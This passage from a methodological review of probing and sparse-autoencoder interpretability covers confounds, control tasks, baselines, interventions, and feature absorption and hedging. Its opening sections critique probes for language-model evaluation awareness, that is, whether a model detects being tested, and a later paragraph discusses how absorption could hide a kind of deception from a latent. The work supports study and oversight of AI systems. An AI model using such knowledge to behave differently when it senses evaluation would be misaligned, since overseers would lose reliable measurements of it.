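The evidence about the usual probe is stronger than the evidence that the crossed probe found evaluation context, partly because all the conversational evaluation prompts come from one dataset, *MuTual*. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) built it from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students, and they note that its grammar is simpler than that of other dialogue datasets. A probe could easily separate lines such as "Ma'am, you forgot your phone" from requests to a chatbot without any information about evaluation. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the free-form requests.

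The cells in benchmark format have a similar problem. People wrote most of the benchmark questions, whereas DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the reformatted requests. A probe that detected the four sources could therefore score as well as one that detected evaluation. The test prompts couldn't distinguish the two probes, because they were a random fifth of the same data.

A simple check would be to relabel the prompts, with the benchmark questions and free-form user requests in one class and the MuTual lines and reformatted requests in the other. These classes don't correspond to evaluation and deployment. If a probe also scored about 98% on them, its score for context would show only that the four sources are easy to tell apart.

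The labels are also questionable, because they record where a prompt came from rather than what it looks like. Nothing in "Ma'am, you forgot your phone" suggests a test, while a user's question with four answer options looks like one even to a person. A model that could recognise tests might therefore classify many of the reformatted requests as evaluation, so the 94.5% would not be entirely error. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) avoids part of this problem by generating 300 prompts, some with content that sounds like a test and the rest with structural signs of one, such as multiple-choice markers.

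*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says the crossed probe recovers "a genuine context signal", but the test can't show that. The study does show that the usual training data can't separate context from format and that the resulting probe followed format almost every time. Devbunova does not claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

### Testing on cells the probe has not seen

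A crossed design prevents a probe from succeeding by using topic or format alone, but the probe might still learn each cell separately. Suppose the mean activations of the 24 cells point in 24 unrelated directions. With thousands of weights, a linear probe can then separate any 12 cells from the other 12. It could learn "positive film prose", "positive hotel lists" and so on, and do well on new reviews from the same cells, even if the network has no common direction for praise.

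The researcher can check for this by training the probe on the 900 reviews of films, books and restaurants, testing it on the 300 hotel reviews, and repeating this with each of the other topics held out. If the cells' directions are unrelated, the probe should score about 50% on the new topic. If praise moves the activations in the same direction for every topic, the probe should also work on the new topic.

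Bernardi, Benna and colleagues call this measure cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). They recorded from 1,378 neurons in monkeys that had learned the correct response to each of four pictures. The experiment had two contexts with different rules and switched between them without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four.

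Ordinary decoders, trained on trials from all eight conditions, could decode most of the 35 groupings. When some conditions were left out of training, few groupings could be decoded in those conditions. After a picture appeared, ordinary decoding of context from one part of the prefrontal cortex was about 90% accurate, but accuracy on left-out conditions was at chance. In a neighbouring region, just before the brain responded to a picture, ordinary decoding was also about 90% accurate, and accuracy on left-out conditions was about 80%. The two regions therefore represented context differently, even though their ordinary decoding accuracy was nearly the same.

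Bernardi and colleagues found the same difference in an artificial network that they trained to classify images of the digits 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. A linear decoder could read all 35 groupings of the digits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but only the two that the network was trained on transferred above chance.

Language models sometimes show a similar geometry. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave LLaMA and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' task. In sessions where a model worked out from a single mistake that the rules had switched, its activations had a more transferable structure. Training the higher layers towards this structure made such sessions 2.7 times as common, which suggests the structure contributes to the behaviour.

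Ordinary decoding may still find the information when a probe fails to transfer, so the failure doesn't show that the information is absent. A probe can also transfer successfully by relying on a confound that correlates with the target in every cell.

In the evaluation study, this test would mean training a probe on the two benchmark-format cells and testing it on the two free-form cells, then doing the reverse. A probe that had only learned to recognize four separate sources should fail. But format is constant in each training set, so a failure could also come from the constant-feature problem described earlier.

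### Splitting by template or source

Researchers can also hold out whole templates or sources. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains its probes on stories from seven of its eight types of event setting and tests them on stories from the eighth. It also keeps the Chinese and English versions in separate runs, because otherwise a probe could train on a translation of a test story.

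*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trains probes to predict language learners' proficiency levels from their essays, then tests them on whole collections held out from training. Exams often set different topics for different levels, so a probe can do well within one collection by recognising the topic. The probe can still learn this shortcut when a collection is held out, but its test score will drop if the shortcut fails on the new essays. If every collection pairs the same topics with the same levels, the shortcut still works.

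This kind of split needs several sources in each cell. MuTual is the only source in the conversational evaluation cell, so holding it out leaves no data from that cell for training. When each class comes from its own source, as in the study of reasoning types, holding out a source removes a whole class. Sahoo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing types of reasoning within a single benchmark.

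### The wording of the prompts

Even when the texts match perfectly, the probe's direction may depend on how the researcher words the contrast. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. According to the paper, this matching makes it unlikely that the probe captures unrelated features.

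Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters. He wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six to present it as deployment, then combined them into 36 pairs around the same task texts. For each pair, he computed the difference between the mean activations in ten language models.

Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings averaged only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording. If the wording-specific parts vary independently, averaging over all 36 pairs would divide their variance by six and raise the common share to about 70%.

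The wording can also reverse a study's conclusion. Noël measured how well each direction separated 400 test prompts and compared the scores of four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 when he changed only the deployment wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

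More test prompts would barely improve the reliability of comparisons between models. With a single pair of wordings, that reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noël estimates that unlimited test prompts would raise it to 0.021 and unlimited wordings to 0.54. These estimates depend on the wordings he chose and come mainly from the four Qwen2.5 models. Low reliability in these comparisons doesn't show that the models fail to represent evaluation.

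A researcher should therefore treat wording as another feature to vary. In a crossed design, this means using several wordings in each cell and keeping some for testing.

### Correlations in the network's training data

With a crossed dataset for the probe, researchers can also study how correlations in the network's own training data affect what it represents. Hermann and Lampinen generated 100 images of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, for a total of 100,000. They drew training sets from these images in which two of the features were correlated, and trained the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 on them.

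Afterwards, they trained linear decoders on images in which the features were uncorrelated, so a decoder for shape couldn't succeed by reading colour.

When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet, but shape much less accurately. At some layers, shape was harder to decode than from an untrained network. When shape and texture were equally predictive instead, shape was easier to decode than texture. In both cases, the feature that was easier to decode after training had already been easier to decode before it.

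In other experiments, one feature determined the label and a second was only correlated with it. Training usually left the second feature about as decodable as before or made it less decodable, and a stronger correlation made little difference until the correlation was very high. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't necessarily lead a network to represent both features well.

Hermann and Lampinen also held out three of the ten values of each feature. For example, they could test a colour classifier on triangles after training it on images without any, to see whether it could still identify colour on a new shape. Researchers rarely have this much control over large language models' training data, so they can't easily repeat such experiments on those models.

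### Rare, impossible and unnatural combinations

If a combination of features is rare, the researcher can look for more examples or write them. But if a language model writes only the missing examples, its style becomes a confound, as with the reformatted requests in the evaluation study. Having the same model write or rewrite the texts for every combination is safer, as in the earlier experiment that compared 37 features of text.

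Some combinations of features are impossible because the confound is part of what the target means. An essay's topic can vary independently of the learner's proficiency, but vocabulary can't vary completely independently of it. A wide vocabulary is part of being proficient, so no dataset can contain highly proficient essays written with only a beginner's vocabulary. A researcher can still show that a probe predicts proficiency, but can't claim that it relies on information entirely separate from vocabulary. A narrower target, such as grammatical accuracy, may be easier to separate from vocabulary.

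Some combinations of features are possible but unnatural. For example, few people would write a request for a poem as a multiple-choice question. Devbunova therefore had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite only requests that suited a benchmark format, so the reformatted requests cover a narrower range of subjects than the free-form ones. Limiting the free-form requests to the same subjects would remove this difference, but the conclusion would then apply only to those subjects.

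A network may also process unnatural texts differently from natural ones. If a probe fails on the unnatural texts, the researcher can run a positive control on the same texts to check whether their unnaturalness is the cause.

When some cells have to stay empty, any conclusion about them depends on an assumption. In the dataset without positive lists or negative Q&As, the researcher can measure the effect of praise in prose and assume it is the same in the other formats. The researcher can test whether the effect is the same across topics, but not across formats, because only prose has both positive and negative reviews.

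If the dataset has no examples in which the features conflict, the researcher can claim only that the network distinguishes the combinations that do occur, such as benchmark questions and free-form user requests.

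## Which controls and baselines give a probe score its meaning?

A crossed dataset removes the confounds that the researcher crossed, but a high score on it can still have other causes. The probe may have memorised labels, or it may read information that the network only passed on from the input. How the researcher splits the data can also distort the score. Each problem needs its own control, because a control that detects one can miss the others.

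### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes the procedure for part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a text has one of 45 tags:

1. Assign one of the 45 tags at random to every word in the vocabulary. If "house" becomes an adverb, it is an adverb wherever it occurs.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags.
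3. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No network can have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can do this only for words in its training texts, so if those make up 95% of the words in the test texts, its highest expected accuracy is about 95%.

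In the earlier dataset with "house", "run" and "walk", a probe that only identifies the word scores 76% on the real parts of speech and 100% on a control task, so its selectivity is −24 points.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. Linear probes were considerably more selective than multilayer perceptrons, which were slightly more accurate on the real tags but memorised far more of the random ones. Reducing the perceptron's hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective while keeping its accuracy high, which the usual regularisation against overfitting did not do.

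Selectivity also affects how to interpret a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. The first layer is closer to the input, so its higher accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. Selectivity also separated ELMo's second layer from a random baseline representation when accuracy did not. A perceptron scored 97.0% on the second layer and 97.1% on the baseline, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the second layer, so it depended less on recognising words there.

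A confounded probe can easily pass this test. Suppose a researcher gives each of the 1,000 reviews a random label. Every review is different, so memorising labels doesn't help on held-out reviews. The probe that reads only punctuation therefore scores about 50% on the random labels. It scores 90% on the praise labels, so its selectivity is 40 points. A probe that reads only praise and is wrong on one review in ten has the same selectivity. Punctuation is a real feature of the activations, and the probe doesn't have to memorise anything to use it.

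Random labels for whole texts are still useful for finding leaks. As Braun points out, a procedure that beats chance on them probably lets information from the test set into training, for instance when the researcher standardises the activations.

### Untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing has a similar problem, since probes can score above chance even on networks with random weights.

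As a remedy, the paper compares probes on a trained network with a baseline of probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of it, for each of three tasks. A result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of the random versions score at least as high as the trained network.

| Task | Network | Random weights | Layers above the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
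| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All except the token embeddings | Final layers |

Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment far better than guessing. Probes on the random networks also did well, probably because random weights still give different words different activations. The average activation over a review then depends on which words it contains, and a linear probe can learn that "wonderful" goes with praise.

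The place names show how much of a probe's score can come from the input. A linear probe on Pythia's token embeddings, before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). After the random layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers improved on this, but most of what the probe could decode was already in the token embeddings.

Comparing a trained network with random networks measures what training added, so a layer may still contain the target even if a probe does no better on it than on the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the token embeddings. The sentiment result, from 1,000 sentences, is also null, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers without becoming significant.

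The choice of test items can make an untrained network look better than it is. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning, and found that many test items also occur in the training data. A simple memorisation rule solved 98% of the items in one part-of-speech dataset, but only 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

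They removed the items that this rule could solve and retested the probes. In 11 of the 17 datasets, probes on random networks lost more accuracy than probes on trained ones. In a dataset about dividing sentences into phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy on BERT and 25% on a random version of BERT. In four of the other six datasets, the rule had solved few items, so removing them changed little. A small gap between a trained and an untrained network can therefore come from repeated test items.

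Probing an untrained network can expose confounds in the wording, such as exclamation marks, because the network's activations also depend on them. This control is much less useful against a confound that a network learns to compute. For example, a lie detector that actually detects compliance with instructions would probably do far better on a trained chatbot than on a random network.

### Reverse prediction

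The wider a random network is, the more a linear probe can read from it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They used a fixed nonlinear function to turn two numbers into 256 values, then fed those values into a small network with random weights. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Such a network computes so many nonlinear functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target.

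One proposed way to tell random networks from trained ones is to predict the activations from the features, as an encoding probe does, and measure how much of the activations' total variance the features explain together. With 1,024 hidden units, this share was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for a trained one. It rose to 0.99 when training included a strong penalty on large weights. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on all three networks.

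Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image model with 768 activations per image, on drawings of people and animals. They probed for 12 numbers that describe where the figures stand. The trained model had a forward R² of 0.88, while a random version had 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. Random features alone therefore did not give near-perfect decoding in this real network. In the reverse direction, the trained model scored 0.18 and the random one 0.02.

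A score of 0.18 is better than it looks, because 12 numbers can't explain more of the variance in the activations than the top 12 principal components do. For one of the two drawing styles, that maximum was 61%, and the trained model reached 35% of it while the random model reached 5%.

Trained networks don't always score higher on this test. On two other image benchmarks, trained models decoded the features better than random ones but had lower reverse scores. The random networks' activations varied along only a few directions, which makes it easier for a few features to explain a large share of that variation.

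A feature can be well represented and still have a low reverse score. Suppose the model of the reviews has 100 activations, a = b = 3, σ = 1, and no correlation between praise and punctuation. A probe for praise is then 99.9% accurate, but praise explains only 9/(9 + 9 + 100), or 7.6%, of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature, which the network relied on, is a real example.

Curved representations also score low, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network represents an angle between −180° and 180° as a point on a circle, without noise. The activations determine the angle exactly, but a linear prediction from the angle explains only about 30% of the variance in the activations.

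### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier trained on the confounds or the raw text, without the network's activations. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network contributed anything. When there are many confounds, training a classifier on all of them is also a practical way to estimate how much accuracy they can produce together.

Braun's study of benchmark contamination shows why probe scores need controls and baselines. To find out whether a model saw a benchmark during training, a researcher can train a probe to separate the benchmark's questions from questions the model has not seen. Some earlier datasets for this purpose used older texts as the seen examples and newer texts as the unseen ones. The two groups then also differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them without access to the model.

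Braun's baseline combines four kinds of information:

- the average of the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple counts, such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that a separate language model assigns to the text

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the baseline has more inputs than the probe. Braun ran simulations without any contamination, using probes on 96 activations. The test gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline also had 96 inputs, and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same number of texts, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, and the activations appeared to add information that they did not contain.

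Braun's solution is to compare the layers with one another. If A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, A₀ the baseline's accuracy, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − A₀) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ A_ℓ.

The baseline cancels out, whatever its size. The test now measures how accuracy changes with depth, so it needs a further correction in case the confounds become easier or harder to decode in later layers. On real models, this correction varied more than the test's null distribution. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun took that variation into account.

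A baseline can also be too strong. The text of a review normally determines whether it is positive, so a large language model trained on the raw text could match any probe for praise, even one that doesn't rely on a confound. The baseline should therefore use only features that the researcher regards as confounds, or be too simple to compute the target. Even then, a tie is ambiguous, because a probe that detects only the target can make enough errors to score no higher than the baseline.

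### Features that the network did not need

A network's activations can carry a feature that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with control datasets, in which the feature has the same value in every training example. They trained networks on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one control dataset, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset.

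They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained the ordinary way. Chance was 50% in both cases. The probe's accuracy at detecting whether the subject or the object was singular or plural also differed by less than a percentage point. The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising verbs or nouns, because its training and test sentences used different ones.

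Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, too, accuracy was similar whether or not tense had varied in training.

They then built an artificial task in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c with accuracy well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that a network may preserve a useless feature simply because it has room for it.

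Probes can't always decode a feature that was useless for the network's training task. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on pairs without negation words, their probe for negation was at chance on balanced data. A control dataset therefore has to test the particular feature and network being studied. This requires training the network again, which is rarely practical for a large language model. A control dataset also controls only the network's training data, so the probe's own dataset may still contain a confound.

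### Running the same analysis on other data

Some errors come from a mismatch between the design and the analysis, even when each is sound by itself. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example from brain imaging. An experimenter compares conditions A and B in four runs. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, which balances the effect of order. Suppose the condition has no effect on the brain signal, and the signal is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second:

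| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose the experimenter trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. With run 1 held out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the training data, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, B has the high value, so the classifier gets both conditions wrong. The same reversal occurs whichever run is held out, and the accuracy is 0%.

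If people also respond more slowly in the second trial, their reaction times follow the same pattern as the brain signal. An ordinary t-test on the reaction times would miss this because it finds no difference between A and B. The cross-validated classifier reveals the problem because it gets 0% on the reaction times as well.

Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend applying exactly the same analysis to three other kinds of data:

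- variables of the design, such as trial order, including the target itself as a positive control
- other measurements, such as reaction times
- simulated data without any effect

A probing study can run into the same problem. Suppose a language model answers true-or-false questions with "A" or "B", and the researcher uses four prompt templates. "A" means "true" in two of them and "false" in the other two. If the researcher holds out one template at a time, two of the three remaining templates give the letters the opposite meaning from the held-out one. A probe that uses only the letter then gets every held-out answer wrong, even though the full dataset is balanced. The researcher can detect this error by running the same analysis with the letter in place of the activations, and can fix it by holding out one template of each kind together.

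A researcher can run the full probing procedure on text length, topic or any other recorded confound in place of the model's activations. If length alone gives 70% accuracy, a probe's 72% on the activations is weak evidence that they encode anything more than length. Running the procedure on simulated noise tests the split and the software, because accuracy should then stay near chance. Neither check can detect a confound that nobody recorded.

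### Interventions

The controls so far test what a probe can read from a network's activations. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can intervene on the activations. If moving a review's activations along the probe's "positive" direction makes the network describe the review more favourably, that direction probably affects the network's judgement.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (*Much Easier Said Than Done*, 2022) compared probing and intervention in four image classifiers. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups, based on how active the units were and how selectively they responded to one class of image. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, and separately set the group's activations to zero to measure how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

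Hayne and colleagues found that probe performance on a group of units agreed only weakly with how much removing those units hurt recognition. Probes did well on units that responded strongly to the class, but also on units that responded mainly to other classes. Removing these other units had no effect on recognition, perhaps because they are less active when the class is present. Recognition suffered most when the removed units were both the most selective and the most active. The groups were the same size, so the number of units doesn't explain why some groups mattered more.

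When researchers add a direction to the activations, random directions of the same length serve as the control, because any large change can disrupt a network and alter its output. In the study of reasoning types, the chosen direction did not clearly beat the random ones.

Moving along a probe's direction can change a network's output more than moving along random directions does, even when the effect comes from a confound. In the model of the reviews, a probe's direction is often a mixture u + kv, where u represents praise and v represents punctuation. If the network's output depends only on punctuation, moving along this mixture still changes the output. Most random directions barely change the output, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to v. The researcher should also test a direction for the confound, as Marks and Tegmark did when they compared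 their truth direction with one for likelihood.

An intervention that has no effect is also a null result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies an input bit X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the bit. A researcher who zeroes one unit at a time could conclude that neither matters, although zeroing both makes the output always 0. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 reveals A's role, because the output changes from 0 to 1.

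An intervention may fail because the change was too small, was made at the wrong layer, or was tested on too few prompts. A report of a failed intervention should therefore give the size of the change and the number of prompts, and include a positive control.

### Which control for which error?

| Control | Error it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorises labels | A probe that reads a confound |
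| Untrained network | The information was already in the input | A confound that the network learned to compute |
| Reverse prediction | A readable feature explains little of the activations' variance | Curved or low-variance representations, which also score low |
| Surface baseline | Known confounds are enough for the score | Confounds outside the baseline |
| Control dataset | The network carries a feature that its task doesn't need | Confounds in the probe's own dataset |
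| Same analysis on confounds | The split turns a balanced confound into a high or low score | Confounds that nobody recorded |
| Same analysis on simulated noise | The procedure is biased even without a signal | Confounds in the real data |
| Intervention, compared with random directions | The probe's direction affects the output no more than others do | A direction that mixes target and confound, or a second pathway |

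## Do sparse autoencoders avoid these problems?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without labels, so confounds in a researcher's small labelled dataset can't affect which latents it learns. Correlations can still cause problems, though. Features that often occur together in the large sample of network activations used to train the SAE can end up sharing a latent. Researchers also interpret a latent by looking at texts that activate it, and the texts they choose can be as confounded as a probe's dataset.

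### Why a sparsity penalty favours merging

In a noise-free version of the model of the reviews, let the vectors for praise (u) and exclamation marks (v) both have length 1, and let each feature be either present or absent. A review with both has the activation u + v. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature must set both latents to 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single merged latent that points along (u + v)/√2 reproduces the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. (Decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1, so the SAE can't escape the penalty by making them longer.)

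Suppose the SAE's training data have the same proportions as the first table of reviews. Praise and exclamation marks occur together in 45% of texts, each occurs alone in 5%, and 45% have neither. With two separate latents, the average penalty is (0.45 × 2 + 0.10)λ = λ. If the SAE adds a third, merged latent for the texts with both, the average falls to (0.45 × 1.41 + 0.10)λ ≈ 0.74λ. An SAE with room for a third latent therefore lowers its penalty by using it for "praise with exclamation marks", even though the network represents the two features separately.

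With only two latents, merging can make reconstruction worse. If the SAE keeps a latent for praise and replaces the other with the merged one, it can't reconstruct exclamation marks on their own, because latents can't take negative values to cancel the praise. Separate latents are better when each feature often occurs alone and λ is small. If one of the features never occurs without the other, merging doesn't make reconstruction worse.

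### Absorption

"Short" is one of many words that start with S. An SAE can use one latent for "starts with S" and another whose direction combines "short" with "starts with S". Only the second latent then needs to be active on the word "short". The sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, and the SAE still reconstructs every word perfectly. But the "starts with S" latent is now inactive on a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

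They first showed the effect in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The other two latents did not change.

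In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly. Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But its activation on the word was about five times as large as the first latent's typical activation, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. When Chanin and colleagues set this second latent to zero, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter fell sharply. After they removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

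Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. The measure used probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption also matters for safety, because a latent for deception could be inactive on one common kind of deception that has its own latent. Looking at the texts that most activate the deception latent would not reveal the gap, since the missing cases are not among them.

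### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when an SAE has too few latents. If two features are correlated, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second feature into the latent that should represent only the first.

One of their examples has a general feature u that occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature v in another 10%. The remaining inputs have neither. Let the SAE have a single latent with the direction

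d = cos θ · u + sin θ · v,

and let it reconstruct each activation h as (h·d)d. If d points exactly along u, the SAE misses v in 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. The error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/3, which gives an angle of about 17° and an error of about 0.07. The best latent therefore points along u + 0.30v. If the general feature instead occurs alone in 10% of inputs and with the specific one in 30%, the best direction is u + 0.85v, an almost equal mixture.

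The reconstruction error causes this mixing, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't always prevent it. In simulations, a strong penalty prevented the mixing when two features were weakly and positively correlated and each could occur alone. When the correlation was negative, the latent included a negative component of the second feature regardless of the penalty's strength. With one latent for each feature, the SAE separated features that were merely correlated.

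To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions further on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, further training should remove those parts. In Gemma-2-2B, the old latents changed more along the new latents' directions than along random directions. The change was much larger in narrow SAEs but still above zero in the widest, which had 65,536 latents. In a separate test with a single extra latent, the new latent responded to links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which is used mainly for such links.

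The width of the SAE affects which error a researcher is more likely to make. In a narrow SAE, a latent for praise may also respond to exclamation marks, which is a confound. In a wide one, the latent may be inactive on some kinds of praise, which can look like a null result. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, but those latents are in effect a narrow SAE and hedge more. Giving the narrow parts less weight in training improved most benchmark scores but did not eliminate either problem.

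### Raising the correlation step by step

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much correlation between concepts it takes to cause problems. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They then made versions of the dataset in which the correlation between two values, such as "positive" and "science", ranged from 0 to 1.

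For each version, they trained SAEs and probes on activations from the same two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They chose the latent that correlated best with each concept in the training data, then measured that correlation again on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were unrelated.

Probes identified the concepts much better than single latents did. The probes and one type of SAE remained fairly stable up to a correlation of about 0.5, but above that most methods, including the probes, got worse. The exception was an SAE that learns from differences between pairs of activations, which held up until the correlation reached 1.

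The model of the reviews gives a similar curve. With b = 3 and σ = 1, the confound's weight k in the discriminant is 0.06 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9, and 0.84 at 0.99. A moderate correlation may therefore do little harm when both features are easy to read, although 0.5 is not a safe limit for every dataset.

Most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe on the latents needed at least ten of them before its performance nearly levelled off, possibly because the grammar expresses each concept with many different phrases and an SAE can have separate latents for them.

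Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each concept, they chose the latent with the strongest estimated effect on it, raised that latent to five times its maximum, and measured the changes with probes at the last layer. They divided the effect on the target by the total effect on all values of the other concepts. Eleven of the twelve averages lay between 0.25 and 0.33, so the total side effect was typically three to four times as large as the intended effect. But that total covers seven to nine values, so the effect on each was usually smaller than the effect on the target.

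These side effects were about as large when the SAE's training data had a correlation of 0.1 as when it was 0.9, so this correlation can't be the main cause. The change to the activations was so large that it may have disturbed other concepts by itself. A latent that correlates with only one concept can still affect several when a researcher changes it.

### How a latent gets the wrong name

Even a latent that represents exactly one feature can get the wrong name. Several studies identified reasoning latents by looking for those that are more active on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. But reasoning texts also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's", so a latent for one of these phrases would pass this test.

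*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why an SAE might isolate the phrase more easily than the reasoning. A phrase can move the activations in the same direction every time, while reasoning varies from text to text and may be spread over many directions. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 along a single direction, and reasoning contributes the same total length spread over 100 others, or about 0.1 along each. If the SAE has a latent for every direction, the sparsity penalty lowers each value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. With λ = 0.4, the phrase's latent keeps a value of 0.8. If the reasoning values are normally distributed, about 95% of them become zero, and the rest keep about 1% of the reasoning's total squared length. This simple model assumes a perfect dictionary, so it shows that the penalty can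 remove most of the reasoning but not how often that happens in a trained SAE.

Ma and colleagues first selected candidate latents in the usual way, by comparing activations on reasoning texts with activations on other texts. The reasoning texts were either difficult maths problems with worked solutions or questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile, a general collection of writing. For each latent, they took its highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average d of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two groups. But the groups also differed in source, subject and format, much like the three benchmarks in the study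 of reasoning types.

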